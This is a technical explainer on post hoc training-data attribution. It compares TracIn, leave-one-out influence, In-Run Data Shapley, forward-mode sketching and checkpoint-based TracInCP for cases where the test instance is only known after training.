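# Post hoc training-data attribution when the test instance is unknown during training

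## What influence analysis measures and when the test instance becomes known

Training-data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples are responsible for something a machine-learning model does. It is also called influence analysis or data valuation. It began in statistics, where people worried that a single outlier could pull a fitted line away from the rest of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it from the outlier tests of the 1960s to deep neural networks. Practitioners now use it to find mislabelled or maliciously planted training data, explain wrong predictions, choose data for the next model and argue over who should be paid for a model's output.

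Several of these jobs start from a prediction that nobody could have identified during training. By the time someone asks about it, training is over, and an investigator can only use what the developer saved from the run or repeat the run.

### Parameters, loss and one step of training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which together form a vector $\theta$ of length $p$. The training set consists of $n$ training instances $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each usually an input paired with the answer the model should give. The loss $L(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an instance $z$ when its parameters are $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla L(z;\theta)$ is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

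Stochastic gradient descent trains a model by repeating such small moves. At step $t$ the training program draws a small group of training instances, the minibatch $B_t$, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters against the average:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|} \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla L(z; \theta_{t-1})$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the update. Training stops after $T$ steps, with final parameters $\theta_T$. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one step. Most large models are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate of the gradient and carries momentum from one step to the next, so the formula above is a simplification, which many attribution methods also use.

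The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. For a model with $p$ parameters, it has $p$ rows and $p$ columns. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) includes experiments on a digit-recognition network with only 240,000 parameters, whose Hessian would still have about 58 billion entries. For large models, methods that need the Hessian have to approximate it.

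### Two meanings of influence

The test instance, $z_{te}$, is the example whose prediction somebody wants to explain. Despite the name, it need not come from a test set, as Pruthi and colleagues remark in a footnote. It can be a chatbot's answer to a customer, for example.

TracIn influence, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced (the name is short for "tracing gradient descent influence"), is a kind of bookkeeping over the training run. Suppose for the moment that every minibatch holds a single training instance. Each step then changes the loss on $z_{te}$ by some amount, and that amount goes to the account of the instance used at that step:

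$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z_i, z_{te}) = \sum_{t:\, B_t = \{z_i\}} \big( L(z_{te};\theta_{t-1}) - L(z_{te};\theta_t) \big)$$

A positive score means that the steps using $z_i$ lowered the test loss overall. The scores of all $n$ training instances sum exactly to the fall in test loss over training.

Real minibatches hold many instances, and a single change in loss does not divide among them without some further rule. Pruthi and colleagues get their rule from a first-order approximation. For a small step, the change in test loss is roughly the dot product of the test gradient with the change in the parameters. That change is itself a sum of training gradients, so each instance in the minibatch receives its own term:

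$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z_i, z_{te}) \approx \sum_{t:\, z_i \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\, \nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t-1}) \cdot \nabla L(z_{te};\theta_{t-1})$$

The dot product is positive when a small move that lowers the loss on $z_i$ also lowers the loss on $z_{te}$. On the digit network, the approximate change in loss at a step had a correlation of 0.978 with the true change across 100 random test instances.

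Leave-one-out influence is older (it goes back to Cook and Weisberg in 1982) and concerns a training run that never took place. Delete $z_i$ from the training set, train again, and compare the two finished models:

$$I_{\text{LOO}}(z_i, z_{te}) = L(z_{te};\theta_T^{-i}) - L(z_{te};\theta_T)$$

Here $\theta_T^{-i}$ are the final parameters of the run without $z_i$. A positive score again means that $z_i$ helped. Scoring the whole training set this way takes $n+1$ training runs. In practice it takes many more, because random initialisation and data order also affect the loss. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating the influence of one instance with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ requires a number of runs at least proportional to $1/\sigma^2$.

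TracIn influence is how far the test loss fell during the training steps on a given instance. Leave-one-out influence is how much higher the final test loss would be if the model had been trained without that instance. The two can be very different. Take a model with one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-2)^2$ on each of two identical training instances, A and B, and also on the test instance. With a learning rate of 0.5 and steps that alternate between A and B, each step halves the distance to 2. The test loss falls from 2 to 0.5, then to 0.125, and so on towards zero. Steps on A account for 1.6 of the total fall and steps on B for 0.4, only because A went first. Leave-one-out influence is zero for both, since training on the remaining copy would still bring $\theta$ to 2.

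Pruthi and colleagues prefer TracIn's notion of influence to leave-one-out partly because of duplicates, since deleting one copy does nothing even when the copies together matter a great deal. But Hammoudeh and Lowd report that identical instances can receive TracIn scores that differ by several orders of magnitude solely because they came up at different points in training. Leave-one-out is probably the better measure for deciding whether to delete an example, and TracIn is probably better for reconstructing how a particular model came to be.

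Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, check their estimates against an intermediate notion, "trajectory-specific" leave-one-out influence. They remove an instance from a single step of a particular training run and keep the minibatches in their original order, which is a smaller change than removing the instance from the dataset.

Two methods can disagree even when both are accurate, because they can measure different kinds of influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, showed this with logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a problem simple enough to allow accurate reference values. They ranked training instances by the effect of one extra gradient step, and again by the effect of re-optimising the model after an infinitesimal change in an instance's weight. The rankings were nearly uncorrelated.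 Replacing the loss with another measure of the model's behaviour, such as its raw score for a class, also changed the ranking. The experiment does not measure the gap between TracIn and leave-one-out influence, because one gradient step from a finished model is very different from a whole training run. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, similarly argue that an estimate of what happens when a developer removes a document does not support conclusions about changing its weight or replacing the data mixture.

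To judge a set of scores, researchers mostly use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*. They retrain the model on random, equal-sized subsets of the training set. For each subset, they predict how the retrained model will do on the test instance by adding up the attribution scores of the subset's members. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and actual results across the subsets, averaged over test instances. A score of 1 means that the predictions rank the subsets in exactly the right order. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models were enough for a stable estimate. Evaluators now usually retrain several times per subset with different random seeds and average the outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) note in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*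 that the computation required limits the test to small scales. Because each prediction is a sum, a high LDS is no evidence about how instances act in combination, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains.

### In-situ and post hoc analysis

In-situ influence analysis computes influence scores while the model is training. Post hoc influence analysis computes them after training, from stored or recomputed quantities. Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey that in-situ analysis "may not be possible" because the test instance "may not be known before model training". As an alternative, they describe storing intermediate parameters during training and doing the analysis later.

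That wording is rightly cautious, because the test instance is sometimes known in advance, which removes the obstacle. Where it is not known, the sentence rules out scoring during training but leaves open how much a later analysis can recover. Pruthi and colleagues more bluntly call the idealised form of TracIn "impractical" because it requires the test instance at training time. That turned out to be too strong as a general verdict. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) score training data during the run, against validation examples fixed beforehand.

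### Sorting uses by when the test instance is known

A developer who wants a model to do well on a fixed benchmark has the benchmark questions before training starts. A validation set, a batch of held-out examples for measuring progress, is also available by then if someone has assembled it in time. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) mentions validation sets defined only after training as a case where in-run scoring fails. Most influence scores are additive over test instances, so a benchmark of a thousand questions can serve as a single target. Matlin and colleagues have fixed targets like these in mind when they propose that attribution should steer pretraining, and they point out that attribution to a fixed target already runs alongside training with low overhead.

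Researchers may compute influence after training even when the target was available beforehand. Matlin and colleagues describe a study in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced the toxic output of a 160-million-parameter language model to its training text. The target was RealToxicityPrompts, an existing collection of prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The researchers computed influence on a trained model and then pretrained models with the tokens linked to toxicity suppressed, which cut toxicity on held-out tests by a factor of four to ten. In principle, they could have computed influence during the original training run.

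The situation is different when the test instance is a model's mistake, because the mistake is known only after training. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), the researchers deliberately flipped some labels in a set of handwritten digits, trained a classifier, chose a test image it misclassified, and listed the ten most harmful training instances. All ten had flipped labels, compared with three out of ten when the same procedure was applied to chest X-rays. The digit image may well have existed before training began, but nobody knew then that the finished model would misclassify it.

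A test instance can be unknown during training because the input does not exist yet, or because the input exists but the model's answer to it does not. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines its test instance as an input together with the label that the final model predicts for it, and describes it as "a priori unknown". If there are ten possible labels, a developer could score a known image with each label during training, then keep the scores for the label the final model predicts. A language model has far too many possible replies to a prompt for this approach to work.

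Hammoudeh and Lowd study data poisoning there, in which an attacker plants a few training instances so that the model mislabels particular targets. For example, a retailer might try to make a spam filter discard a competitor's emails. The defender does not know the target, but can look for unusually influential training instances, because an attacker who can add only a few needs each one to have a large effect. After training, the defender computes influence scores for the test instances that raise concern and flags any with an abnormal number of highly influential training instances. These concerns may arise months after training.

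Reinforcement learning raises a similar difficulty because it can teach a model habits that nobody asked for. Once users notice such a habit, developers may want to know which rollouts (responses the model generated and then trained on) caused it. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) studies this question with a deliberately planted habit, so that answers can be checked against the known cause. In ordinary use, developers don't know in advance which habits will appear, so they cannot write a test instance for one until someone has seen it.

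In complaints about copied text, the test instance is also unknown during training. It is a passage that the model wrote for a user after release, and the writer or publisher who complains wants to know which training documents influenced it. Wang and colleagues give the New York Times lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI as one reason why attribution matters. When people are paid for supplying training data, the test instances are known from the start if payment depends on contribution to a fixed benchmark, but not if it is a royalty on each generated text. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) argues for doing the heavy computation while the developer prepares the model, so that each later query needs little.

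Searching for mislabelled training data requires no test instance from outside the training set. The usual tool is self-influence, the influence of a training instance on its own loss, with $z_i$ in both places of the formula. In the first-order version of TracIn, the dot product then becomes the squared length of the instance's gradient, which depends only on the training data and the current parameters. A mislabelled instance tends to score high because few other instances push the model towards its wrong label, so most of the push comes from the instance itself. Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ranked the images by self-influence. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for the two other methods they tried. They computed these scores from saved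 checkpoints, although every test instance was a training instance and so was known before training began. In a real search, a person would still have to check the list, since a high score can also belong to a correctly labelled but unusual image.

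## Scoring during training, and why it needs the test instance

A developer who has the test instance before training begins can easily compute TracIn scores while the model trains. The program evaluates the test loss before and after each step and keeps a running total of the changes for each training instance.

Training on minibatches requires a rule for dividing each change in loss among the examples in the minibatch. Pruthi and colleagues used a first-order approximation. Wang and colleagues introduced In-Run Data Shapley, which uses a rule from cooperative game theory to compute influence scores while the model trains. It hardly slows training on a small language model.

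### Sharing out a single training step

The Shapley value, introduced in 1953, divides the proceeds of a joint project among its players. A player's share is the amount by which the proceeds rise when that player joins a group of the others, averaged over all possible groups, with each group size weighted equally. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: a player who never adds anything gets nothing, players who contribute equally get equal shares, the shares add up to the total proceeds, and a player's share in two projects combined is the sum of that player's shares in each.

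In the original version of Data Shapley, the players are training instances and the proceeds are the performance of a model trained on the group. Every group then needs its own training run. Wang and colleagues instead treat each training step as a project of its own. The players are the members of the minibatch, and the proceeds of a group $S$ are the fall in test loss if only the gradients of $S$ had gone into that step:

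$$U_t(S) = L(z_{te};\theta_{t-1}) - L\Big(z_{te};\ \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla L(z;\theta_{t-1})\Big)$$

They subtract in the opposite order, but with the sign used here, a positive score means that the instance helped. The score of a training instance is the sum of its shares over all steps. At each step the shares add up to the actual change in test loss, so the scores of all training instances add up to the fall in test loss over training, as in ideal TracIn.

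Each step's calculation starts from the parameters the real run had reached. If $z_i$ had been missing from step 100, step 101 would have started from different parameters, but the scores don't account for this. They describe the actual run and don't estimate leave-one-out influence.

Computing exact Shapley values takes too much computation, because a minibatch of 16 has 65,536 possible groups and each would need a trial step and a fresh evaluation of the test loss. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate $U_t$. To first order, the $U_t$ of a group is a sum over its members, so an instance adds the same amount whichever group it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value. It equals the dot product of the instance's gradient with the test gradient, multiplied by $\eta_t/|B_t|$, exactly as in the minibatch formula of Pruthi and colleagues. To first order, then, the Shapley value gives a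 justification for the TracIn score but does not change it.

The second-order version does change the number. It subtracts a term for the interaction between $z_i$ and the rest of the minibatch:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\Big)^2\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t-1})^\top H_{te} \sum_{z_j\in B_t}\nabla L(z_j;\theta_{t-1})$$

Here $H_{te}$ is the Hessian of the test loss at $\theta_{t-1}$. Suppose a minibatch contains five copies of the same helpful text. Their gradients point in the same direction, so their sum is large. If the test loss curves upwards in that direction, the correction lowers the score of every copy. The first-order formula would give each copy full credit, even though adding the fifth copy reduces the test loss less than adding the first.

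### All the dot products from one backward pass

A training program computes gradients with a backward pass, which works through the network from the loss to the first layer. For speed, it processes the whole minibatch together, which gives only the sum of the instances' gradients. The obvious way to get each instance's gradient is to run a separate backward pass for each instance, but this slows training by at least a factor of the minibatch size.

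Wang and colleagues avoid this with what they call the ghost dot-product, an adaptation of a technique from privacy-preserving training. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For instance $i$, let $a_i$ be the vector entering the layer and $b_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector leaving it. The gradient with respect to the weights is the outer product $a_i b_i^\top$, and the dot product of two such matrices splits into two small pieces:

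$$\langle a_i b_i^\top,\ a_{te} b_{te}^\top\rangle = (a_i\cdot a_{te})\,(b_i\cdot b_{te})$$

If the layer has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the gradient on the left has about 2.4 million entries. The right-hand side needs only one dot product of length 768 and another of length 3,072. An ordinary backward pass already computes every $a_i$ and $b_i$, so the program never has to build an individual gradient at all. (With text, each $a_i$ and $b_i$ is a matrix with one column per token, and the saving depends on the length of the sequence.)

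To obtain $a_{te}$ and $b_{te}$ as well, the program adds the test instance to the minibatch and runs a single backward pass on the sum of all the losses. To avoid training on the test instance, it then assembles the parameter update from the $a_i$ and $b_i$ of the training instances alone, which takes no further backward pass. The second-order score needs only one extra backward pass, because the product of $H_{te}$ with the summed gradients is the same for every member of the minibatch.

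### Speed and accuracy on GPT-2

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the smallest GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on the Pile, a public text collection. On one A100 GPU, training with first-order scoring ran at close to normal speed, while training with second-order scoring took about twice as long as ordinary training. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing the individual gradients directly.

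Wang and colleagues measured the approximation error by drawing 20 random groups from a minibatch and comparing the approximate proceeds with the true ones. The first-order error was generally below 5% at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and below 10% at $10^{-4}$, and the second-order error was generally below 2% and 4%. The errors were larger at the lower learning rate, even though Taylor approximations improve as steps shrink. Wang and colleagues attribute this to dividing by the change in loss, which is so small at a low learning rate that numerical errors become relatively large. These figures are for one step of plain gradient descent and don't measure how errors build up over 500,000 steps.

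Because scores were available during the run, they could also track how a training source's influence changed over time. For a test passage of mathematics, general web pages had positive influence in the first few iterations, then negative influence, and finally almost none. In another experiment, they scored about 10 billion tokens of the Pile against its validation set. Around 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores, and a new model trained without those texts needed about 25% fewer iterations to reach the same test loss.

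A third experiment, on copyright, used GPT-4 to rewrite training passages to varying degrees and treated the rewritten versions as test instances. After a heavy rewrite, the original passage still ranked about 32nd in influence among some 320,000 training texts. For a new text that only shared its topic, the original ranked around 144th, while a search by word overlap placed it below 20,000th. Wang and colleagues conclude that some copyright owners should receive royalties even for output that doesn't resemble their work. That may be right, but in-run scoring could measure these influences only because the rewritten passages were available during training.

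### A version for Adam

The formulas above assume plain gradient descent, but Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW. They used the gradient-descent score as an approximation and reported that it worked well in practice. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how good this approximation is and derived a replacement.

Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, keeps a running average $m_t$ of past gradients and a running average $v_t$ of their squares, and moves each parameter by

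$$-\eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An instance's gradient enters both the numerator and the denominator, so the effects of the members of a minibatch no longer add up, and the ghost dot-product doesn't apply. Ding and colleagues restore additivity by treating the averages from before the step as fixed and replacing the denominator with a linear approximation around its previous value.

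On GPT-2, their version processed 87.85 samples per second, compared with 92.41 for ordinary AdamW training, and used practically the same memory. Handling each instance separately cut the speed to 25.58 samples per second and used two and a half times the memory.

The paper's main evidence against the gradient-descent score is a correlation of only 0.11. This figure seems to come from comparing two separate training runs, one with each optimizer, so it reflects a different model as well as a different formula. A fairer test uses a single Adam run and compares each instance's score with its measured effect on an Adam step. In that test, the gradient-descent score had a correlation of 0.84 (the paper also gives 0.74), and the Adam version reached 0.999. The gradient-descent score is clearly worse, but still useful as a stand-in. The test measures the effect of only one step, so the 0.999 doesn't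 account for momentum, through which an instance's gradient continues to move the parameters in later steps that don't include that instance.

Ding and colleagues also repeated the rewriting experiment, with a model of 82 million parameters and about 1,000 training texts. When the test text quoted part of the original word for word, the original's average rank was 3.4 with the Adam version and 166 with the gradient-descent version. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the gradient-descent version had ranked the original first out of 320,000. Such different results from the same formula suggest that the training set-up matters at least as much as the correction for Adam.

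### Acting on scores before the run ends

A developer who scores examples during training can use the scores immediately. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) do this in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* for reinforcement learning, where a language model trains on its own answers. Before each round of updates, their program computes the gradient of the loss on a validation set of worked answers that people preferred. It scores each new answer by the dot product of that gradient and the answer's own gradient, discards the answers with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

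They compared this with PPO, the standard algorithm it modifies, on five models and three sets of reasoning problems. Exact-match accuracy was higher in all fifteen cases, by 3 to 13 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from the validation answers, which PPO alone doesn't use, so the result is only indirect evidence that the scores are accurate.

All of this work used test instances chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues list this requirement first among the limitations of their method. For test instances that become available only after training, they suggest saving checkpoints and using those to approximate the scores later.

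### Why the scores cannot be computed in advance

The ideal TracIn score for step $t$ is $L(z_{te};\theta_{t-1}) - L(z_{te};\theta_t)$. Evaluating either loss requires both the test instance and the corresponding parameters. During training, the program has the parameters but not the test instance, and it overwrites the parameters at each step until only $\theta_T$ is left. To compute the score once the test instance is known, the program must therefore load earlier parameters saved during training or recompute them.

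The first-order formula has the same limitation. One of its two factors, the training gradient $\nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t-1})$, is available during training, and a program can save a compressed copy. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) does this, adding 2.6% to training time when adapting a language model with a billion parameters. But computing the other factor, the gradient of the test loss at the same $\theta_{t-1}$, requires both the test instance and the old parameters.

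A model with one parameter is enough to show the difficulty. It predicts $\theta x$, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. Every input $x$ is 1, $\theta$ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The program trains first on instance A, with label 2, and then on instance B, with label 0. The gradient on A is $0-2=-2$, so $\theta$ rises to 1. The gradient on B is then $1-0=1$, so $\theta$ falls to 0.5.

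| | $\theta$ | Loss if the test label is 1 | Loss if the test label is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the step on A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the step on B | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If the test label is 1, A scores 0.5 and B scores −0.125. If it is 0, A scores −0.5 and B scores 0.375. Both scores change sign even though the training run is identical, so there are no correct scores for the program to compute until someone supplies the label.

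The finished model and the training set also aren't enough to work out the scores, because two runs on the same data can produce identical models even though B hurt in one and helped in the other. Suppose that $\theta$ had started at −2 and the program had used B before A. Then $\theta$ would have moved to −1 and then to 0.5, the same final value as before. But for test label 1, B would score 2.5 instead of −0.125.

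Before the test instance is known, a program can store enough information to compute the scores later. In this small example, it could store a formula. For a test label $y$, the score of A is $y-0.5$ and the score of B is $0.375-0.5y$, so storing two numbers per training instance is enough to compute the scores for any label. This is possible because the loss is a simple function of $\theta$. Nobody has a comparably short formula for a neural network and an arbitrary future input, so the safe general approach is to store the parameters themselves, as Hammoudeh and Lowd describe.

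### Leave-one-out influence can start earlier

The argument so far depends on TracIn's definition of influence, which uses the test loss at every training step. Leave-one-out influence uses the test loss only at the end of training, so more of the computation can be done before the test instance is known.

To see how much, give every training instance a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training. Ordinary training sets all the weights to 1, and setting $w_i$ to 0 removes $z_i$ while keeping the order of the data and all other randomness as they were. The final parameters are then a function of the weights. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, collect the derivatives of many test losses with respect to all the weights in one matrix $Y$, and by the chain rule it factors:

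$$Y = V^\top J$$

Each column of $V$ is the gradient of one test loss at the final parameters. $J$ has a row for each parameter and a column for each training instance, and column $i$ describes how the final parameters change with $w_i$. The estimated leave-one-out influence of $z_i$ is minus the corresponding entry of $Y$, because removing $z_i$ lowers $w_i$.

$J$ doesn't depend on the test instance, so a program can compute it before anyone chooses a test label. In the example above, the final parameter is $w_A(1-0.5w_B)$, so $J=(0.5,\,-0.5)$. If the label is 1, the test gradient at $\theta=0.5$ is −0.5, and the estimates are 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. Retraining without each instance gives 0.375 and −0.125. If the label is 0, the estimates are −0.25 and 0.25, and retraining gives −0.125 and 0.375. All four estimates have the right sign, but their sizes are rough because removing one of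 only two training instances is a large change to approximate with a derivative.

The size of $J$ is a problem. One model Chen and colleagues study is an image classifier with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training images, which is small by current standards. Its $J$ would have 500 billion entries, or two terabytes at four bytes each.

Programs can compute products with $J$ in two directions. Reverse-mode differentiation starts at the end of training from a test gradient, which is a column of $V$, and works back through the steps. One sweep gives the influence of all $n$ training instances on that test instance, which is why *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses it to compute influence after training. The sweep cannot begin without the test gradient, which requires both the final model and the test instance.

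Forward-mode differentiation runs alongside training and needs no test instance. For plain gradient descent, the program starts each column of $J$ at zero and updates it at every step:

$$J_t^{(i)} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,J_{t-1}^{(i)} - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t-1})\ \text{ if } z_i\in B_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the average Hessian of the minibatch. If $z_i$ is not in the minibatch, the program leaves out the last term. The first term carries earlier effects forward. A shift in the parameters at one step changes the gradients at the next, and the Hessian describes by how much. In the example, the step on A sets A's column to 1, and the step on B halves A's column to 0.5 and sets B's column to −0.5.

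Each column is as long as the parameter vector and needs its own Hessian product at every step, so the memory and computation required for the full matrix grow in proportion to $n$. With 50,000 training images, training would take tens of thousands of times as much computation as usual.

One forward pass alongside training can compute $J$ times any single vector for a small multiple of the normal compute, which is much less than the whole matrix requires. If a developer already suspects that questions will come up about a particular publisher's articles, the vector can have a 1 for each of those articles and a 0 everywhere else. The product describes how the final parameters shift with the weight of the whole group. When a disputed text appears later, the dot product of this result with the text's gradient gives a first-order estimate of the group's influence on it. The developer needs to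 know the training data in question beforehand, but not the test instance.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) removes that condition too. Its motivating case is an artist who finds that a model has produced something close to their own work, and wants to know whether it would have done so without their work in the training data. Neither the output nor the complaint exists during training. Gunn's scheme runs forward differentiation in several random directions, each a random mixture of all the data weights, and stores the results. Someone can later choose a test measurement and a small set of training instances, and combine the stored results to estimate what the measurement would have been without those instances. The scheme also computes higher derivatives in each direction, so it doesn't have to assume that the effects of removing instances add up.

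The number of directions needed for a prediction error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, whatever the size of the training set. Training time and storage grow by the same factor. The guarantee assumes what Gunn calls stability, which means that the derivatives of the measurement with respect to the data weights shrink fast enough as their order rises, and that their overall size does not grow with the training set. The evidence for stability so far is a small set of experiments on microgpt, a minimal language model.

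This is an exception to the rule that nothing can be done without the test instance, but it takes a lot of compute. An error of 0.01 requires roughly 10,000 directions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and so about 10,000 times the compute of normal training. The error is also absolute, while the influence of a single instance is usually tiny. With $k$ directions, the noise in a first-order estimate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the combined size of all the influences (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the influence is spread evenly over $n$ instances, each instance's influence is $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that combined size, so picking out one of them takes about $n$ directions, as many as the full matrix has columns. The scheme looks better suited to influences far above the average, or to groups of related instances.

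### Scoring against a stand-in validation set

A developer who cannot know the test instance might try to approximate it with a varied set of validation instances $z_1,\dots,z_m$. They could score the training data against these instances during the run, save the totals, and later use them for whatever test instance turns up.

First-order scores are linear in the test gradient, so it is possible to write down when this works. Suppose that the gradient of the new test instance is a fixed combination of the validation gradients at every step:

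$$\nabla L(z_{te};\theta_{t-1}) = \sum_{q=1}^{m} c_q\,\nabla L(z_q;\theta_{t-1}) \quad\text{for all } t$$

The same combination of the stored totals then gives the first-order TracIn score of every training instance. In the one-parameter model, the gradient for test label 0.25 is always a quarter of the gradient for label 1 plus three-quarters of the gradient for label 0. Combining the scores from the table in those proportions gives the correct scores, −0.25 for A and 0.25 for B.

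The coefficients have to stay the same throughout the run. If the new test instance resembles one validation instance early in training and another one later, no single combination of the totals will be right, except by luck. Keeping each step's scores separately doesn't solve the problem, because finding the coefficients for a step requires the new test gradient at that step's parameters. Fixed coefficients seem unlikely in a large network, because the web pages whose influence on the mathematical passage went from positive to negative suggest that the relations between gradients shift a good deal during training.

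For leave-one-out influence, the condition has to hold only once, at the final parameters. Chen and colleagues tested how well even this weaker condition holds. With the image classifier, they computed exact influence scores for 50 of 500 test images, with all ten classes equally represented, and approximated the scores of the others by the best-fitting combination of those 50. They then removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and calculated the linear datamodeling score over all 500 images. The score was 0.22, compared with 0.91 when every image had its own exact scores. The 0.22 includes the 50 images with exact scores, so the average for the other 450 must be only about 0.15. When 100 images had exact scores, the overall score rose to 0.34.

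On a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, 50 stand-ins out of 500 gave 0.27, compared with 0.995 for exact scores. These conditions favor stand-ins, because Chen and colleagues fitted each combination using the new test instance's own gradient and an extra pass through training for each stand-in. Five pictures of each kind of object were still a poor guide to which training images influence the model's loss on another picture of the same kind.

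Scores computed on a validation set predict the average scores of future test instances much better than the scores of any single instance. If the future instances come from the same source as a large validation set, their average gradient will be close to the validation set's at every step, so their average scores will be close too. A developer can therefore learn during training which data generally helps the model on that kind of input. To compute scores for a particular wrong answer that a user reports after release, the developer has to use what they stored or run the training again.

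## Saving checkpoints and computing influence from them afterwards

Developers commonly save checkpoints at regular intervals, if only to resume a run after a crash. If they also keep the training data, they can use these checkpoints to estimate TracIn influence for a test instance chosen after training.

The work has two phases. During training, the program saves the parameters and the learning rate at $k$ steps, $t_1,\dots,t_k$. Once the test instance is known, an investigator loads the first checkpoint and computes the gradient of the loss on the test instance and on every training instance. They take the dot product of the test gradient with each training gradient and multiply it by the learning rate. They then repeat this at the other checkpoints and add up the results for each training instance:

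$$I_{\text{TracInCP}}(z_i, z_{te}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_{t_j}\, \nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t_j}) \cdot \nabla L(z_{te};\theta_{t_j})$$

Pruthi and colleagues named this score TracInCP, with CP for "checkpoint".

### From TracIn to TracInCP

Getting from TracIn influence to TracInCP takes three approximations.

The minibatch formula for TracIn comes from the first-order expansion. It still requires the parameters at every step that used $z_i$, and most of those parameters no longer exist.

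Using a few checkpoints avoids this problem. Pruthi and colleagues replace the parameters at each step with the first checkpoint saved after it. They assume that training goes through the training set exactly once between checkpoints, so that each instance has one term per interval, and that the learning rate is constant within each interval. They also leave out the batch size, which doesn't affect the ranking if it stays the same throughout training.

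The remaining approximation is to score every training instance at every checkpoint, regardless of which minibatches contained it. This changes nothing if training makes exactly one pass over the data between checkpoints, since every instance then has one term per interval anyway. But developers often train a language model on each document only once, in which case TracIn has a single term for a document, while TracInCP has $k$ terms, some from checkpoints saved before the model saw the document. Pruthi and colleagues need the one-pass assumption only to show that the scores add up to roughly the total fall in test loss, and they consider TracInCP useful without it.

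Even when the assumption holds, the sum can be far off if the steps are large. In the earlier one-parameter model with two identical training instances, A and B, each step halves the distance to the best value and the test loss falls by 2 in total. If the program saves a checkpoint after each pass through A and B, TracInCP gives each of them about 0.13. If it saves one before each pass, they get about 2.13 each, so neither pair of scores adds up to 2. Real training steps are much smaller, but using TracInCP scores to rank instances is still safer than reading them as amounts of loss.

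### Identical instances get identical scores

In both versions of the example, A and B have the same TracInCP score, whereas TracIn gives A a higher score because training used A first. Identical instances have identical gradients at any checkpoint, and the TracInCP score doesn't depend on when training used each one.

Pruthi and colleagues remark in a footnote that ignoring the order of the training data makes TracInCP "in a sense" an improvement on the ideal definition, because another run would use a different order. Hammoudeh and Lowd develop this argument in their work on data poisoning. Two copies of an instance have the same influence when averaged over all possible orders, and TracInCP approximates that average without extra training runs. In one of their experiments, the median loss on a group of very similar images varied by seven orders of magnitude within a single pass through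 the data. TracIn assigned much more influence to the images from early in the pass, although the model learned much the same thing from all of them.

Data order still affects TracInCP indirectly, through the parameters in the checkpoints. Averaging scores over several training runs reduces this effect. Someone reconstructing how one particular model came to be may not want to average across runs, and for them TracInCP discards relevant information.

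TracInCP also does not account for whether the model trained on an instance. Pruthi and colleagues also interpret the formula as the influence that an instance would have had if the program had used it at each checkpoint. Under this interpretation, a developer can legitimately score examples from outside the training set, which could help in choosing new data. In a copyright dispute, however, a high TracInCP score for an article is not evidence that the developer trained on it. The investigator has to check the training data to establish that.

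### The experiments of 2020

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracInCP mainly by searching for wrong labels in CIFAR-10. To imitate real labelling errors, they first trained a classifier on the correct data, then gave each altered image the incorrect label that the classifier rated most likely. Training on the altered data reduced test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. They saved checkpoints over 270 passes through the data, used every 30th, and computed gradients for the last layer only.

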